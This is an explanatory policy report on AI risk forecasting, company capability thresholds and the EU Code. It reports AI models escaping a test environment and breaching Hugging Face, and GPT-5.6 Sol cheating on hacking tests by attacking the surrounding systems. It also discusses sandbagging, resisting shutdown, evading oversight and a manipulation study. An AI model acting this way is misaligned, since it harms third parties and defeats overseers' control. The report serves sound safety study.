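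For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, a few months after they answered. A company that trusted the forecast would have expected at least five years to build tests and safeguards before the capability arrived, and would have had almost no time.

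The same experts put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI passed that virology test. They put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, but at only 0.4% if AI companies also blocked attempts to get round their safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders. Policymakers can use forecasts like these to judge what an action might achieve, which they can't do with a single probability of disaster.

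It would be natural to conclude that people always underestimate AI, but a laboratory trial soon produced the opposite error. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet and others also had language models from mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict how many would complete all three core tasks:

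| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two groups of novices was not statistically significant, so the trial found no clear benefit from AI. The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. One trial with only 17 virologists is weak evidence that superforecasters are generally better at such questions. We can also learn little from the trial about the models of late 2026.

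The two biology results suggest that AI did well on tests sooner than people expected, but then gave less practical help than they expected. Moving every forecast earlier would fix only the first error. The conditional forecasts also need checking. The virology condition had already been met when Parry and colleagues ran their first survey, yet their forecasters put the risk of a similar outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, not the 1.5% in the conditional forecast. The panels and definitions differed, but it seems that forecasts of how much more worried people would be if a model passed a test may not hold once a model passes it.

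### Should policymakers use the numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't rely on probabilities of human extinction from AI. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, as car insurers do, or with a trusted model of how something works, as astronomers can for asteroid impacts. Extinction from AI has no close precedent and no such model, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk by 2100 at 12% or more, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

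A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of very rare events are accurate. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold, but such events almost never happen, so the two get nearly identical scores. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to tell them apart reliably by Brier score. They suspect that real estimates are too high, partly because people who already think AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it.

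Forecasters reply that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and that a number is clearer than a word like "unlikely", which people interpret in very different ways. Narayanan and Kapoor make such guesses themselves when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. Forecasters also argue that changes in a forecast are informative. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion. But wars have many precedents, so this example is weak evidence about forecasts of extinction.

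Narayanan and Kapoor seem to be right to distrust probability estimates of extinction. The tournament review found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also advise anyone who must use such estimates to prefer superforecasters to AI experts. That advice looks weaker, because superforecasters did worse on the AI questions.

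Their objection matters less for deciding what to test, because a safety team needs to know roughly when a model will be able to do something specific, not the probability of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can usefully forecast milestones like that. The Delphi study's figures fall between extinction probabilities and milestone forecasts, since it should be possible to check in 2030 whether most of the catastrophes occurred.

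*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND that language models mostly drafted under human direction, finds that the field has too few resolved forecasts to judge calibration. It advises planners to use forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for, and not to treat any single estimate as the answer. It also recommends agreeing in advance on observable events that would trigger a rethink, such as AI completing software projects that last several weeks.

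### Timeline estimates in the EU Code

The EU Code of Practice asks companies for milestone forecasts of this kind. Under Measure 1.1 of the safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, a company that signs must define tiers for at least some of its systemic risks. It must then estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The chapter also asks companies to consider current research trends when they identify risks, which fits the tournament's finding that it is hard to forecast more accurately than by extrapolating trends.

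Companies may base their estimates on "aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates produced with other providers". Pooling would probably help, because combined estimates were better than most individual ones in both the reef study and the tournament. It would help less with errors that everyone shares, and nearly all the tournament's forecasters erred in the same direction on AI. Pooling could also make a late predicted date look more trustworthy than it is.

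The Code leaves pooling forecasts optional. A taskforce of signatories, chaired by the EU's AI Office, works on applying the Code consistently. Its safety discussion on 17 July 2026 covered monitoring how people use models after release, and clauses that let a company relax its limits when a competitor deploys something unsafe. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) doesn't mention pooled forecasts.

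The companies' own estimates could still be more accurate than outside panels' estimates, because their staff can see models that nobody else has tested. But a company has a reason to place the next tier far in the future, since reaching it may mean expensive safeguards. The AI Office could check for this by keeping each dated estimate and scoring it when the model arrives.

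## From harm scenarios to capability thresholds and tests at AI companies

The EU Code asks companies to estimate when a model will reach a new tier of risk, which requires them to define the tiers first. Google DeepMind and OpenAI define theirs by working back from a possible disaster to the abilities a model would need to cause it.

### How Google DeepMind sets a threshold

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, contains the company's rules for severe risks. The process runs roughly like this:

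1. **Name the harm.** The company covers four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and models that greatly speed up AI research or undermine human control.
2. **Trace the pathways.** Staff identify the main foreseeable ways in which a model could lead to severe harm.
3. **Find the minimum.** They look for the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause that harm.
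4. **Set the threshold.** This minimum becomes a Critical Capability Level. Before releasing a model that reaches it, Google normally requires a "safety case", a detailed argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.
5. **Test early.** "Early warning evaluations" test the model on the specific scenarios. Testers try to give it the tools and computing power that real users might add.
6. **Leave a margin.** An "alert threshold" flags a model that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

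Suppose the harm is a criminal group shutting down many hospitals at once. The group could get in through an unknown flaw in software the hospitals share, or by tricking staff into giving up their passwords. Either way, it must then move through each hospital's network unnoticed. A threshold that required a model to find unknown flaws would be too high, because the group could succeed with stolen passwords.

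Testers could then build a mock hospital network and divide the attack into ten stages, with all ten counting as the critical level. If new models have been completing one more stage every two months, and full assessments are six months apart, a model could gain three stages between assessments, so the alert threshold should be seven. If progress became twice as fast, it should be four. Google may test more often or move its alert thresholds if rapid progress makes the margin too small.

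When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and plans a response. If the model still seems far from that level and the risk is acceptable, Google may reset the alert threshold. This is reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy, but it also means that a company in a hurry can change its own threshold.

Version 3.1 added lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. So far there are two. One covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The other covers models that understand their own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that they would significantly undermine human control. Google assesses the remaining risk at these levels too, but doesn't require a safety case. Cyberattacks and manipulation have no tracked level yet.

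The published thresholds leave a lot to judgement. For cyberattacks, a model reaches the critical level if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. "Uplift" means help beyond what attackers would have without generative AI. Two testers could easily disagree about how much is sufficient, and Google accepts that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

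### Techniques for finding the pathways

Google identifies risks using internal lists, staff expertise and outside research, but it doesn't describe a particular technique. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories that AI companies could borrow. Three of them are especially useful for tracing pathways to harm.

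Scenario analysis works forwards from the present. Participants choose a few driving forces, combine them in every consistent way and write a story about how each combination might arise. For example, they might ask whether anyone will be able to download the best models, and whether governments will regulate AI strictly. Two yes-or-no questions give four scenarios, and the participants look for risks in each. The result depends heavily on who takes part, because the technique gives no guidance on which forces to choose. Koessler and Schuett also warn that there is little evidence that such scenarios come true, so companies shouldn't treat them as predictions.

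The fishbone method works backwards from an unwanted event to its causes. Participants write the event at the head of a fish-shaped diagram, add categories of causes as the bones, and keep asking "why?" until the answers stop being useful. In an example from aviation, a tyre fails because the tyres don't match, and they don't match because someone replaced an old one with a newer version. An AI company could put "the model avoids being shut down during a test" at the head. Asking why under the category "test procedure" might reveal that nobody watches the model when one researcher hands over to the next, which is easy to fix. But the method misses causes that reinforce each other.

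Causal mapping, which Cremer and Whittlestone used to look for "canaries", or early warning signs, can show feedback loops as loops of arrows. For example, if one company releases a model early, its rivals may cut their testing to keep up, which pushes the first company to release its next model even earlier. A causal map shows what influences what, but usually not how likely any of it is.

### Risks without tests

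OpenAI is more selective about which risks get a threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company fully tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
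- **Net new:** nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people suffer the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it.

Three areas met all five criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI tests its frontier models in these areas before release. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

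The "measurable" criterion makes some sense, because a threshold that nobody can measure can't trigger anything. But it excludes emerging risks when foresight is most useful, since even a plausible and enormous danger could have no threshold because nobody has worked out how to test for it. The last criterion also tends to exclude slow harms, like those of a sycophantic chatbot, which OpenAI handles under other policies.

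OpenAI puts some of the excluded risks into five Research Categories: a model acting for long periods without human direction, deliberately underperforming in tests, copying itself and resisting shutdown, undermining safeguards, and helping with nuclear or radiological weapons. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for these risks and, where feasible, to publish summaries of its findings. Some of the categories already affect other decisions. For example, if a model seems to be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI may assume a cautious upper bound on its true ability. The categories are a sensible way to get tests built, but they have no thresholds, and OpenAI sets no deadline for developing them.

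They also cover only risks that somebody has named. In the first version of the framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI promised to "continually run a process" for finding unknown categories of catastrophic risk, which it called "unknown-unknowns". It also promised to forecast known risks, to gain lead time for safety measures. Aleksander Madry, who led OpenAI's preparedness team, told the US Senate that the search for unknown unknowns was a dedicated workstream.

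The best-documented result of that workstream is a public competition. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* reports hundreds of entries and ten winners, whose ideas included starting a financial crisis in a strategically important country and tampering with patients' medicine doses. Although OpenAI had asked for less obvious risks, about 70% of entrants stressed persuasion, which was already on its list. Participants in horizon scans also drift towards familiar issues.

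The competition was useful, but OpenAI had promised a continuous process. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI's account of how it chooses risks includes no separate workstream for unknown ones. The company relies instead on a "holistic risk assessment" that draws on its own research and outside feedback. Some of the search for unknown risks may continue as part of that assessment, but the specific promise of a continuous process seems to have lapsed.

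### Harmful manipulation at two companies

Persuasion, the entrants' main worry, is also where the two companies have differed most:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI makes persuasion one of four tracked risks |
| April 2025 | OpenAI drops it |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds a critical level for harmful manipulation |
| March 2026 | Google DeepMind describes its studies with human participants in detail |
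| April 2026 | Google labels its manipulation threshold "exploratory" in version 3.1 |
| May 2026 | OpenAI also calls its approach "exploratory" and favours monitoring after release |

On OpenAI's 2023 scale for persuasion, a model would reach the top level if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI later dropped the category, explaining that persuasion didn't fit its criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It kept its ban on using its products for political manipulation and continued to investigate influence campaigns.

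OpenAI brought manipulation back as a risk in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework sets capability tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but not for manipulation. OpenAI argues that for risks such as influence campaigns, monitoring after release often works better than testing a model beforehand.

Google DeepMind thought its research on how AI manipulates people was far enough along to support a threshold. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced one based on that work. It applies to a model that could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, where severe harm could reasonably result.

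Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants first said what they thought of a public policy, how they would divide money between two investment funds, or which of two food supplements they preferred. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. In half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear. In the rest, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. Participants then gave their view again and decided whether to act on it, for example by investing part of a bonus.

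The model outperformed the cards most clearly in finance, less in public policy and least in health. In health, the model without manipulation instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs that people already leaned towards. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's responses contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers had asked for manipulation, and 8.8% when they hadn't. Yet on most measures, people's beliefs and actions didn't differ significantly between the model with those instructions and the model without them. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less belief change.

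Counting manipulative tactics is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their effect on people, and a safe result in one subject or country may not hold in another. It is less clear how to set a threshold from these results. The measures of influence include honest persuasion as well as manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues also could not ethically cause real harm, and they don't say in their main text how large an effect would reach Google's critical level.

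The studies still weaken OpenAI's case for relying mainly on monitoring, since they show that a company can learn a good deal before release. Monitoring also provides no lead time, because people are already using the model. But OpenAI has a point about influence campaigns, because monitoring is more likely to catch people who use a model to write propaganda aimed at others. Google DeepMind tested a model that manipulates the person it is talking to, and left out this kind of use. A company worried about manipulation therefore probably needs both monitoring and pre-release testing.

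### Astra and the Critical threshold

Cyber risk is a better test of the method, because a model has now reached a threshold that its developer wrote years in advance. OpenAI's 2023 framework set two conditions for Critical cyber capability, either of which was enough. The first was finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws (zero-days) "across all software projects" without human help. The second was planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. In 2025, OpenAI changed "all software projects" to "many hardened real-world critical systems". This made the first condition much easier to meet, and the change was right because a model would be dangerous long before it could break into all software.

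On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model. The company paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and monitored the model whenever it acted as an agent.

OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra met the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on an existing test of its ability to exploit known flaws. Because Astra might already have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two zero-days. Working with experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026),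 it was the first model to pose a "critical" cyber risk under OpenAI's framework.

Because of the designation, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and planned to give only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber abilities at first. It also trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In a set of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public case of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

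OpenAI anticipated this risk well, naming the capability more than two and a half years before it suspected a model of having it, and recognising it before release. It used the lead time less well. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified good enough safeguards. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but on 18 August, when it already suspected Astra of having the capability, it was still promising a revision. It ended up pausing some work and continuing the rest under stricter controls while it strengthened its safeguards over several weeks. OpenAI could have specified adequate safeguards much earlier, though it could reply that it had them by the time it confirmed the designation.

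Another reason for the revision, besides Astra, was that other OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explained that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they improve, so it needed an approach that covered training as well as release. It paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold until late August. The new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers.

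OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI built a test based on the incident, using very hard hacking tasks that a model could cheat on by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This looks like a good test, but OpenAI built it only after the harm had occurred.

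It is also unclear who at OpenAI now looks for unexpected risks. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had disbanded its preparedness team and divided the work among existing teams. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies disbanding it. A spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety. OpenAI already tracks those three areas, but a risk outside them could easily have no one responsible for it.

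### Treating a possibility as a fact

Some critics think this way of reasoning gives imagined futures too much weight. In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised ethicists who argued that if nanotechnology made something possible, society had to deal with the consequences now. He complained that the "if" disappears by the second half of the argument, so people treat a speculative future as though it were already on its way and have less attention left for present problems.

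A defender of capability thresholds can reply that a threshold remains conditional. OpenAI wrote its Critical cyber threshold in 2023, but it restricted Astra only when test results gave it a reason to. If no model had ever come close to the threshold, the main downside would have been some unnecessary testing.

This is a good answer for decisions about releasing a model, but it doesn't fully answer Nordmann. Companies choose which tests to build before they measure anything, and money spent on an imagined harm isn't available for an established one. A measured capability may also be weak evidence of harm, as the contrast between AI's virology test scores and Active Site's laboratory trial suggests. So a company still needs to check the later steps of its scenario after a model has passed the first.

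### What the EU Code requires

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU Code commit to much of this process. Under Measure 2.1, they must run a structured search for systemic risks from their models. They must also include four risks whatever the search finds: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. This helps explain why OpenAI covers manipulation in its 2026 document after dropping persuasion from its own framework.

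Measure 2.2 of the Code requires companies to develop scenarios for each risk, and Measure 3.3 requires them to use those scenarios to model how the harm could come about. The number of scenarios and their level of detail need only be appropriate, so two companies could do very different amounts of work and both claim to comply.

Under Measure 3.2, companies must test their models. Some of that testing must be open-ended, to look for unexpected behaviour and find the limits of what a model can do. Open-ended testing is probably the most valuable requirement for risks that nobody has named.

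Each company runs this search on its own models, and the AI Office then has to judge whether the search was thorough enough. That will be difficult if the office has no view of its own about which risks are coming. The foresight unit that the chapter's drafters proposed could provide that view. It could also compare companies' scenarios and ask the other companies about any risk that only one had identified.
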